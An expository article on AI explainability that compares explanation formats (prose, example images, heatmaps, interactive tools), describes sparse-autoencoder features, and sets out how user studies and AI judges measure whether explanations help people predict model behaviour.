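# Explaining model behaviour with examples, contrasts, maps and interactive tools

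## What an explanation format is and why it might matter

An explanation of an AI model is information that helps a person understand why the model produced a particular output, or how it tends to behave. Most current models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very large set of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make models easier to understand. The US defence research agency DARPA formally outlined the field in 2017 and divided its work into generating an explanation and presenting it to a user. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) note in *Explanation User Interfaces* that designers often treat presentation as secondary. But every explanation has a format, the form in which it reaches its user, such as a paragraph, a row of images, a diagram or a tool with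 controls. Studies with users can test whether other formats help people understand a model's behaviour better than prose does.

### One feature, five explanations

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) presents a case in which a unit of activity inside an image model grows stronger whenever a photograph of a bird shows white tail feathers. One could explain this unit with a sentence, such as "responds to bright white tail feathers", or with the photographs that produce the strongest response. One could also show a pair of photographs of similar birds, only one of which has a white tail, or a heatmap that colours in the tail on a single photograph. Another option is a slider that strengthens the unit as the user drags it, making the tail in a reconstructed photograph brighten towards white.

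These explanations differ in content as well as format. The row of photographs leaves open whether the unit responds to the tail's colour, its pose, its prominence or the fact that the bird is flying. The heatmap shows which part of the image matters, but not which property of that part. The sentence gives the colour, but not how much white is needed or on what sort of tail. If someone learns more from the slider than from the sentence, the reason may be the slider's format, or it may be information that the sentence lacks.

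A designer can change an explanation's format without changing its content. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that estimates a heart patient's risk of readmission. A method called SHAP splits the estimate into contributions from factors such as the patient's age, laboratory results and earlier hospital stays. The designer can then present the same contributions as a bar chart, a table or a few lines of text.

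Cognitive science has a classic explanation of why format might matter even when the information is the same. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent when a reader could infer everything in one from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if each inference is also as quick and easy in one as in the other. Sentences present information in sequence, whereas a diagram arranges it by location on a plane and often shows directly what a reader of the sentences would have to work out, sometimes with great effort. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) spells out the analogy with computers, which can store the same data in several ways, each suited to different processing. On this account, changing only the format should save readers time and prevent slips. A patient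 reader of the worse format would eventually reach the same conclusions, but could not do so if the information were missing.

Few studies vary only the format of an explanation. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) combined three types of explanation for a computer-vision model with four presentations: static, with a filter, with labels that appear on demand, and with an option to edit the image. Its 24 participants worked through the twelve resulting mock-ups. However, the labels and edited images add information that the static version lacks. *ExCritique* (2026) came closer to comparing format alone. Its 16 participants judged a model's explanations in an interactive interface and in a spreadsheet-style one. Both held the same types of information, but the spreadsheet-style interface lacked the interactive filtering and coordinated charts.

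The format of an explanation may affect whether users notice it, even when the content is the same. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gave players of a fast-paced game the same explanations from an AI partner as either text or audio. Average scores were close, 113 with text and 116 with audio, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. But several players in the text group said they had not noticed the explanations until later sessions.

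### What needs explaining, and to whom

An explanation can cover a single output (why did the model label this photograph a hawk?) or a general tendency (does it rely on the background when it labels hawks?). Researchers call the first kind local and the second global. An explanation can also describe what one part of the network responds to, but this does not explain an output unless someone also shows that the part influenced it.

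The internal parts that researchers most often try to explain are features, which are directions or units inside a network that respond to some property of the input. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, and a direction is a particular mix of those numbers. Single units, called neurons, are poor candidates for explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) summarises one leading account of this, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

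A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the sharing. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the standard form. If $h$ is the list of $d$ numbers at some layer, the autoencoder computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where $z$ is a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, and $\hat{h}$ is an attempt to rebuild $h$ from them. Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. A single layer can yield a great many: the autoencoders that Meng and colleagues used have about 262,000 features each. None of them comes with a name. In the usual procedure, researchers run the model over a large collection of inputs, pull out the ones that activate a feature most, and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common.

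Language models also produce a kind of explanation themselves, called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning text a model writes before its answer. This is the conventional format for showing a model's reasoning, and *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared several interactive formats with it. How easy a chain of thought is to read doesn't show how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computed, but readers easily take it for a transcript of the computation.

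Dhar and colleagues distinguish four audiences for explanations. Developers know the technology and want to debug it. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know their own field and must act on the output. Validators, such as auditors, know something about both the technology and the field. Subjects are the patients and customers whom a decision affects, and they may know little about either. Dhar and colleagues expect developers to prefer numbers and interactive tools, and subjects to need ordinary language. These are reasonable guesses, but a designer would want to check them with the people concerned.

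### The case for going beyond words

The argument for other formats rests on three premises.

First, a sentence carries little detail. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that a word is useful because it leaves out most of what is particular about a thing, so people can use it in many situations. When language models write the descriptions, their training can remove more detail. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that conventional captioning models learn mainly from descriptions of whole images, and so favour objects over fine textures. In the white-tail case, such a model might well write "bird in flight".

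The premise is true, but it does not show that the lost detail was worth having. Hewitt and colleagues themselves stress that a full printout of a network's arithmetic explains nothing, even though it leaves nothing out. Comparing a sentence about a feature with images can also mislead, because the sentence is usually a summary of the feature's most activating images, so the comparison partly measures how much the summary left out. Gu and colleagues made this comparison using an AI judge, a model that takes the user's place. The images did better, but that result concerns content at least as much as format.

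The next premise is that some of what a model represents has no name. Hewitt and colleagues start from the view that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They cite the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have reflected a pattern in the board position that nobody had a concept for. They also cite work that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which shows that people can learn concepts they have no word for. Similarly, Gu and colleagues report that people find many of their image features hard to describe.

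The lack of a word for a concept is not by itself a reason to explain it with pictures. Hewitt and colleagues partly concede that a long enough description can capture anything, but they argue that a paragraph is too clumsy to think with in place of a word. They propose coining new words instead. A row of images gives instances of an unnamed concept, but the viewer still has to form the concept from them and may form the wrong one.

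The last premise is that fluent prose convinces people whether or not it is true. Dhar and colleagues warn that a textual explanation can omit uncertainty and give a false sense of understanding, and that its "rhetorical polish" can undermine accountability when an institution uses it to justify a decision such as refusing a loan. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) offers some support for this worry. It found that model-written text raised people's perceived understanding and trust across all seven kinds of chart and heatmap it accompanied, although perceived understanding can also rise because actual understanding has risen. Dhar and colleagues also say that heatmaps can lead users to read too much into them and that numbers can hide uncertainty by seeming objective. The premise therefore favours pictures only if prose misleads people more than pictures do.

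### The case for words

Language can state a rule that pictures can only suggest. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in a language model that responds to a politician's last name when it follows the person's title. Ten snippets of text in which the feature is active would fit that rule, but they would also fit "famous surnames" or "capitalised words in news stories". A sentence stating the rule excludes those alternatives. Exceptions and negations are even harder to depict. Another pattern in the paper matches colour words only in a political context, so it covers "Green Party" but not "green apple". Pictures have no sign of their own for "only", "unless" or "never", and a designer who adds a red cross or a caption is borrowing from language. Words also combine, so a reader who knows "white", "tail" and "in flight" can understand a claim about any mixture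 of them.

Boggust and colleagues argue that natural-language descriptions of features are vague, inconsistent and long-winded. In one example, a description discussed years, times and numeric references when the feature simply matched the string "54". They propose a stricter notation, with components for exact strings, word forms and categories of meaning. The median description in this notation was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for one common method of writing descriptions in English. Some of the problems with explanations in sentences therefore come from how people and models write them, and more precise language may fix these problems without pictures.

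Ordinary prose also needs no training to read. To read a bar chart of SHAP values, by contrast, a reader must know what a contribution to a prediction is and what a negative one means. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, judged "if–then" rules easy for people to understand, but noted that researchers had tested them with users less often than examples or importance scores. Prose loses this advantage when it is full of technical terms, because it then takes as much training to read as a chart.

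Finally, language models can now write explanations in bulk. According to Meng and colleagues, researchers have automatically described millions of sparse-autoencoder features. Newer methods skip some of the steps. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, researchers give a model a blank white image, artificially activate one feature, and ask the model what the image shows. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a system that turns a language model's internal activity directly into English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), one component of the system writes a description, another tries to rebuild the original activity from it, and training improves both together as the rebuilt version gets closer to the original.

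Descriptions generated in large numbers can still be poor. Meng and colleagues list the faults that researchers have found in automatic descriptions of features: some are too broad, some fail to distinguish a feature from its neighbours, and some miss the feature's effect on the output. A natural language autoencoder learns to make its descriptions useful to another network, but not necessarily to a reader. Images can also be handled at scale, since software had to collect the examples before a model could summarise them. Words are easier for a reader to look through, because a researcher can search 262,000 labels for "tail" but would need something like labels to search 262,000 rows of photographs that way.

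### What user studies should find if the arguments hold

If the problem is that sentences lose detail, people who have seen examples should predict a model's response to new inputs (researchers call this simulatability) better than people who have read a sentence. The difference should be large for fine distinctions, such as those between similar birds, and disappear where an everyday word fits. If the problem is that some concepts have no name, people should learn to sort new inputs correctly but struggle to say what they are sorting by.

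If the persuasion premise is right, adding prose makes users accept more of a model's answers, including wrong ones. To test this, researchers have to include answers they know are wrong and count how often users catch them, because trust ratings don't measure whether users accept wrong answers.

If the case for words is right, people who read a sentence should do better than people who see examples when inputs are unlike any they were shown, or when the behaviour depends on an exception or an absence. Newcomers should also do better with words on a first attempt, though this advantage should shrink as they get used to the chart or tool. The arguments for words and for other formats concern different behaviours and different people, so both could be right. A study that averages over easy and hard features, or over doctors and patients, could therefore miss two real differences between formats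 because they run in opposite directions. Formats may also perform about equally once researchers equalise their content, in which case choosing a format is mostly a matter of choosing what information to include.

### Formats in use

Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on explanation interfaces, found through searches between June and December 2024. They recorded visual explanations 76 times, text 50 times, natural language (a separate category) 6 times, audio 3 times, tangible objects twice and video once. Heatmaps were the most common visual, followed by bar charts and trend lines. They counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones, but interactive interfaces may be overrepresented because the search terms included "interact".

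Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, found a more even split in literature searches from September 2023 and January 2024. Of 85 articles that described their designs, 44 used interactive explanations and 42 used static ones, with one article using both. Three used video and one used speech. Both surveys predate the newest systems for writing explanations automatically, so the share of text has probably grown since. Designers who combined media most often paired graphics with text, so many of the people in these studies were given both.

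## Setting the user's task and testing whether an explanation helps

Whether an explanation helps depends on the user's task. An auditor may need to predict how a model will treat untested cases. A programmer needs to catch errors in model-written code, and a doctor has to decide for each patient whether to follow a model's advice. Other users want to learn a skill to use later without the model. An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not another. For example, a doctor who learns that a hospital model relies heavily on age can better predict its estimates, but she still may not know whether its estimate for a particular patient is right.

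### Matching the measure to the task

| What the user must do | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's outputs | Share of outputs predicted correctly (simulatability) |
| Catch the model's errors | Share of answers correctly judged right or wrong (verification accuracy) |
| Decide when to rely on the model | How often the user accepts wrong advice (overreliance) and rejects right advice (underreliance) |
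| Improve a skill | Score on new problems, without the model's help |

When users predict a model's output, they are right if their prediction matches it, even if the model is mistaken. When they check an answer, they have to judge whether it is true. A subject expert who has never used the model might check its answers well but predict them badly.

Reliance needs two measures because users with the same overall accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose a model gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right. A user who accepts everything judges 80 correctly, but her overreliance is 100% because she accepts all the wrong advice. A second user accepts 70 of the right pieces and 10 of the wrong ones, and rejects the rest. She also judges 80 correctly, and her overreliance is only 50%, but she rejects one in eight pieces of good advice. Which user did better depends on how serious each kind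 of mistake is. Ma also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour and varies with workload, time pressure and users' confidence in themselves. Some experimenters therefore ask users for their own answer, then show them the model's and record whether they switch.

To measure whether people have learned a skill, the tester has to take the model away. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an earlier study that taught people about blood alcohol content and then had them predict new cases. People trained with cases that had been changed to give a different result scored 63.6%, those trained with causal explanations scored 61.4%, and a control group scored 59.0%.

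Kenny and colleagues list further purposes, including improving the model itself and getting people to act on a recommendation. For recommendations, they multiply whether a person follows the advice by the benefit of following it, so sound advice that nobody follows scores zero. They also count user engagement as a purpose, which can conflict with good reliance. An explanation that persuades people to watch more of a service's recommended films increases engagement, but an equally persuasive explanation in a hospital could lead doctors to accept wrong advice.

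### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers test simulatability in two main ways. In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, and predict what the model will output after someone changes the input. In either case the tester compares accuracy with and without the explanation:

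$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

If people predict 60% of outputs correctly without an explanation and 70% with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

Ten points are harder to win when people already do well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

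$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A rise from 60% to 70% then counts as 25%, and a rise from 90% to 95% as 50%. The second figure is much less stable, because a few lucky guesses can change it a lot when the denominator is small. Reporting both versions is best.

Perfect prediction may also be impossible, because many models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. A tester can reduce this problem by running the model many times on each input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 responses per prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses,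 but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". To give each test question a clear answer, the researchers counted an edit as changing a behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 points, counted it as having no effect if the rate moved by 15 or less, and left out the cases in between.

### The 2020 experiment

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran what they described as the first tests to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. Their 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

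The study compared five types of explanation. LIME gives each word or personal attribute a weight for its effect on the prediction, and Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same prediction whenever it applies. A "decision boundary" explanation lists edits that lead step by step to the opposite prediction. The prototype method shows a typical case that the model treats as similar to the input, along with the words or attributes that matter most to the similarity. The fifth type, a composite, combines the other four.

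In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Keeping the explained examples separate from the test inputs matters because some explanations give away the answer, as LIME does by showing a predicted probability. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted how changes to an input would affect the model's output, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. They had to answer every question, so a method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases.

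LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.25 points, with a margin of error of 8.83, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, with a margin of 8.55. No other method, including the composite, clearly helped. Hase and Bansal analysed their results by type of data and by type of test, which gives twenty overlapping comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the twenty would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so these two successes are weak evidence for either method.

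Prototypes did not help in the forward tests, where the estimated change was −2.64 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned, so a forward test of this kind partly measures memory. If users will have the explanation on screen in practice, participants should have it on screen during the test.

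### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Hase and Bansal also had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" These ratings did not predict whether people got the next question right. For film reviews, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy between a 2.9-point fall and a 5.2-point rise. LIME had the highest average rating on the reviews, 4.78, but raised accuracy by only about one point. On the census records, the composite had the second-highest rating and raised accuracy by a third of a point, while LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain. The intervals do not rule out a modest link between ratings and accuracy, but a designer could not safely choose between explanations by asking people which one they find more illuminating.

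Much of the early evidence on format consists of such preferences. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 online workers pairs of explanations and asked which was better. When similar examples from the training data were one of the options, workers chose them in 89.6% of comparisons for images, 70.9% for audio and 84.8% for heart traces. For short texts they preferred LIME's highlighted words, at 70.4%. Workers also judged whether each prediction was right, but the researchers used those answers only to screen out careless participants. They did not measure whether any explanation helped people predict outputs or catch errors, so the results cannot show that examples helped anyone understand the models. People may like an example because it resembles the input and makes the prediction look reasonable.

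Preferences matter to a designer because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. But preference and confidence are both different from how well people perform the task. Ma's survey describes an "illusory confidence" in which people believe they understand a model better than they do. To detect it, a tester needs to measure both confidence and accuracy for the same people on the same questions.

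### A baseline for explanations in words

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help users predict what the models will do. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind today's best. They answered yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each model wrote two kinds of explanation, a chain of thought before the answer and a justification after it.

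The study tested only GPT-4's explanations with people. It used 50 questions, each with seven altered versions, and 28 volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The volunteers saw an original question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version. In a second round, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation in view. Their accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

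The average gain was small and varied somewhat between types of question. When the altered question added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% without the explanation to 82% with it. When the altered question overturned an assumption, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than tossing a coin. One original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no because Oscars have the wrong shape and weight. The altered version asked what would happen if someone modified the Oscars to match standard pins. An explanation of the first answer may not show how GPT-4 would answer the altered question. With only 100 predictions for each type of alteration, differences of a few points between types may be due to chance.

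The volunteers' written comments suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and went wrong when it contained a plausible detail with no bearing on the new answer. For example, one volunteer concluded from a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs that the model would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth ran the same kind of test with AI judges instead of people, using explanations from all three models. Chains of thought raised the mean accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, by 30.2 percentage points, and justifications raised it by 31.5. For the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The volunteers gained only 2.0 points, but much of the difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error, while the volunteers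 had to choose yes or no.

In one condition, for example, GPT-4 wrote the chains of thought and GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 69.3% after it read the explanations. The share of questions it guessed on rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the share of those guesses that were right rose from 82.6% to 86.8%. If it had still answered only 59.1% of questions, its overall accuracy would have risen by about 2.5 points, similar to the volunteers' gain.

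Verbal explanations raise people's scores by about two points on a task where they start at 61%. A picture or an interactive tool needs only a small gain to match that baseline, provided the test is equally hard.

### Base rates and other shortcuts

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what someone would score by always guessing the same answer. If a model answers yes 80% of the time, a person who always predicts yes scores 80% without understanding anything. Someone who reads the explanation and scores 76% looks worse, although she may have correctly predicted many of the model's noes. One remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for the inputs where the model answers yes and those where it answers no, then average the two, so that always guessing the same answer scores 50%. Another is to test people on equal numbers of each.

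If a model is usually right, users can also predict its output by giving the true answer and ignoring the model. In a counterfactual test, they can repeat the model's original answer, which works when few of the changes alter the output. Hase and Bansal blocked both shortcuts by using equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and by choosing changes that had an even chance of altering the output. They also told participants about this balance and checked that they understood it.

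Balancing makes a test of understanding fairer but less realistic. In practice a good model may be wrong only once in fifty cases, and users who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one. A study of overreliance would therefore benefit from a second test with errors at their normal frequency. That test has to be much longer, because it must include enough wrong answers to measure how often people accept them.

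### A fair comparison of formats

Suppose a designer wants to know whether hospital staff understand a readmission model better from a bar chart or from a paragraph. The chart shows that age raises a patient's estimated risk by six points, that laboratory results raise it by four, and that having no earlier hospital stay lowers it by three. For a fair comparison, the paragraph has to include all of these factors and numbers. If it says only that "age was the main factor", staff may do better with the chart because the paragraph leaves out the numbers. To check that the two versions contain the same information, the designer can give a few people unlimited time with each, ask them to write down every fact in it, and compare the lists.

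Even rewording an explanation can change its content. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used an AI judge to compare two ways of presenting the parts of a passage that had most influenced a model's answer. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model explained. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that fluency adds little and the information matters more. The rewriting model was told to be concise, so it may also have dropped some of the detail that made the quoted sentences useful.

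Text can rarely match the content of a photograph, so a designer who compares the two is testing complete explanations and not format alone.

The trial also needs a group that gets no explanation. Hase and Bansal, like Hong and Roth in their study with volunteers, tested each person first without explanations and then with them. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but people may also do better the second time because they have practised. A group that takes the test twice without explanations shows how large the practice effect is.

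Another group should get a random explanation that looks genuine. In the hospital example, the designer could shuffle the contributions so that the chart gives age's six points to a different factor. If staff do equally well with real and shuffled charts, the improvement came from something other than the information in the chart, such as spending more time on each case. Researchers have run such a trial with random heatmaps. They can also use random explanations to test whether people rely on advice simply because it comes with an explanation.

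A stricter control for explanations in words is to replace the model's explanation with one that another model wrote for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues did this with AI predictors. The models' own explanations produced normalised gains of 30% to 36%, compared with 28% to 33% for explanations from other models. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with an AI judge. Llama-3's chains of thought raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama-3 and by 18.2 points when it was predicting other models. In both cases, most of the benefit came from information about the subject or the question, and only a small part was specific to the model. Without this control, researchers could conclude that an explanation helped users understand a heart-disease model when it had mainly taught them about heart disease.

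If the designer tests a static paragraph against a chart with filters, both the medium and the interactivity change, so the designer can't tell how much each contributed to the result. Testing four groups separates the effects: a static paragraph, an interactive paragraph, a static chart and an interactive chart. Comparing the two charts with the two paragraphs gives the average effect of the chart, and comparing the interactive versions with the static ones gives the average effect of interactivity. In 2022, Ma listed medium and interactivity as separate choices and noted that researchers had explored neither much.

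### How many people to recruit

Many trials are too small to detect the differences they look for. For two separate groups with expected accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation of the number of independent judgements each group needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 60% to 70%, the sum in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and $n$ is about 353.

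Answers from the same person are correlated, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person answers $m$ questions and the correlation between their answers is $r$, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 671 judgements, or 68 people. A trial with four groups, given a paragraph, a chart, a random chart or no explanation, would need 272 people.

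Asking each person 30 questions instead of ten only reduces the number of people needed per group from 68 to 46. The size of the expected effect matters far more. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 279 people per group at ten questions each. Detecting a gain as small as the one Hong and Roth measured would take about 9,200 independent judgements in each of two separate groups. Testing the same people twice takes fewer, which is a good reason to do so when practice effects are small.

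A trial samples questions as well as people. If everyone answers the same ten questions, the trial may show only that charts help with those ten. Hase and Bansal accounted for this by resampling both people and questions when they calculated their margins of error. Those margins were mostly 8 to 13 points, so a useful gain of five points could go undetected.

### When AI judges can stand in for people

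AI judges cost little to run, and a designer can complete thousands of trials with them overnight. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models matched people better than others. Kenny and colleagues have since run a broader test, adapting five human studies for 14 models and checking whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average score was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means an identical order, 0 no relationship and −1 a reversed order.

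That average is encouraging, but several of the studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, a score of 0.5 means the judge swapped two neighbours in the ranking, and a designer could be choosing between those two formats. Performance also varied by task. Claude 4.8 Opus reproduced the human ranking exactly in the teaching and reliance studies, but scored −0.50 in a study where people used explanations to improve a model.

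Kenny and colleagues explain why a ranking can survive even when the scores are wrong. If a judge scores every format 15 points too high, the order stays the same. It is certain to hold as long as the judge's errors for two formats differ by less than the true gap between them:

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the human average for format $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the judge's error for it. AI judges are therefore most dependable when explanations differ greatly. They are less dependable in a careful comparison of formats, because formats with equal content may truly differ by only two or three points, and a slight bias towards text could reverse their order.

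How much an explanation helps also depends on the judge's own ability. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved their two strongest predictors by about 5 points and the other three by 11 to 12, because the strong ones did better to begin with. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI predictors a transcript of a model's behaviour and then added one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. An auditor who finds the transcript harder to interpret might still benefit from such a tool, or might be more confused by it. In a text-classification task run by Kenny and colleagues, the AI judges did so well unaided that explanations could add little.

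Results from studies with AI judges also differ on which verbal explanations help most. In Hong and Roth's January study, chains of thought and justifications helped about equally. In their later study, which used questions about a passage, chains of thought raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points and justifications by 3 to 4. Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen models on patient records and similar data, and found that explanations written for users helped more than chains of thought. The different tasks may account for these mixed results. A chain of thought about a passage often reveals whether the passage contains an answer, which helps a judge with other questions about the same passage.

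In the most direct comparison with people, the AI judge made the same yes-or-no predictions as Hong and Roth's volunteers only about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations. Random guessing would agree with them half the time.

Kenny and colleagues gave their judges importance scores for input features as written numbers, whereas a person might see coloured bars or highlighted words. We can't learn from a judge that reads "age: 0.42" whether people notice the longest bar or misread the colour scale. Even a judge that receives the image lacks a person's eyesight, patience and working memory, which are the main reasons to expect format to matter when the information is the same.

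AI judges are more useful before a human trial than in place of one. *ConSim* (2025) treats them as a large-scale approximation that can justify paying for a study with people. A designer with twenty candidate explanations could use several judges from different companies to discard those that add nothing over a no-explanation control, then test the rest on users. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how a model can invent 50 participants with varied backgrounds, whose reasoning researchers read to see whether they understood a question as intended. A designer can then fix ambiguous wording before recruiting anyone. But simulated participants can be more accurate than real ones, so a question they all understand may still confuse people.

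Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 independent runs per judge, which recovered 93% of the rankings from their full data. More runs make the judge's average more precise, but they do not reduce any consistent difference between the judge and human users.

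## Choosing examples that show what a model does

Nobody can look through a million photographs or watch a program play thousands of games, so anyone explaining a model with examples has to pick a few. Random selection shows what is common, but a small sample will usually miss rare behaviour, even when it matters most. Choosing the most extreme cases can reveal rare behaviour but doesn't show what is common. Researchers have developed different selection rules for features, classes of inputs and agents (programs that take a series of actions towards a goal).

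### Top examples for a feature

A feature's top examples are the inputs in a large collection that activate it most. Many image networks compute a feature's activation at each position in a photograph, which gives a grid of numbers called a feature map. Researchers can average each photograph's grid and rank the photographs by the result.

Feature visualisation makes an image instead of finding one. Software starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the feature more active. The raw results look noisy, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother, more natural pictures. A photograph of a dog also contains fur, a collar and perhaps a lawn, any of which might activate the feature. Supporters expected synthetic images to isolate what the feature responds to.

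*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of whether synthetic images help people predict the activity of features inside a network. The researchers used Inception V1, an image classifier. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images or ordinary photographs, and the researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

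Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found the same ranking, and extra photographs helped more than extra synthetic images. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't. Features that specialists had picked as especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

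These scores are close to the best that examples could achieve, because Borowski and colleagues chose test photographs from the two extremes of activity. If the reference images show white-tailed birds and the choice is between another white-tailed bird and a lorry, participants can answer correctly by matching the general look of the photographs, without knowing whether the tail matters.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether reference images help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes a feature's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the feature and covered a square patch in each. One patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that they thought would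 activate the feature more. There were five groups of 50 online participants, and each participant answered 18 scored questions. Four groups saw nine reference images, which were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

| Task | Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images | No references |
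|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the strongly activating photograph (2020, 10 people) | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92% | 82% | Near 50% |
| Same task (2020, 23 people) | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91% | 72% | Not tested |
| Same task (2020, 23 people) | 1 strong | 73% | 64–65% | Not tested |
| Pick the less damaging patch (2021, 50 people per condition) | 9 strong | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |

The mixed and blurred references also produced scores of 66% to 67%. Surprisingly, the blurred photographs did no better, even though they directly showed which part mattered. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The simple rule of choosing the copy whose main object was still visible scored 63% without any reference images.

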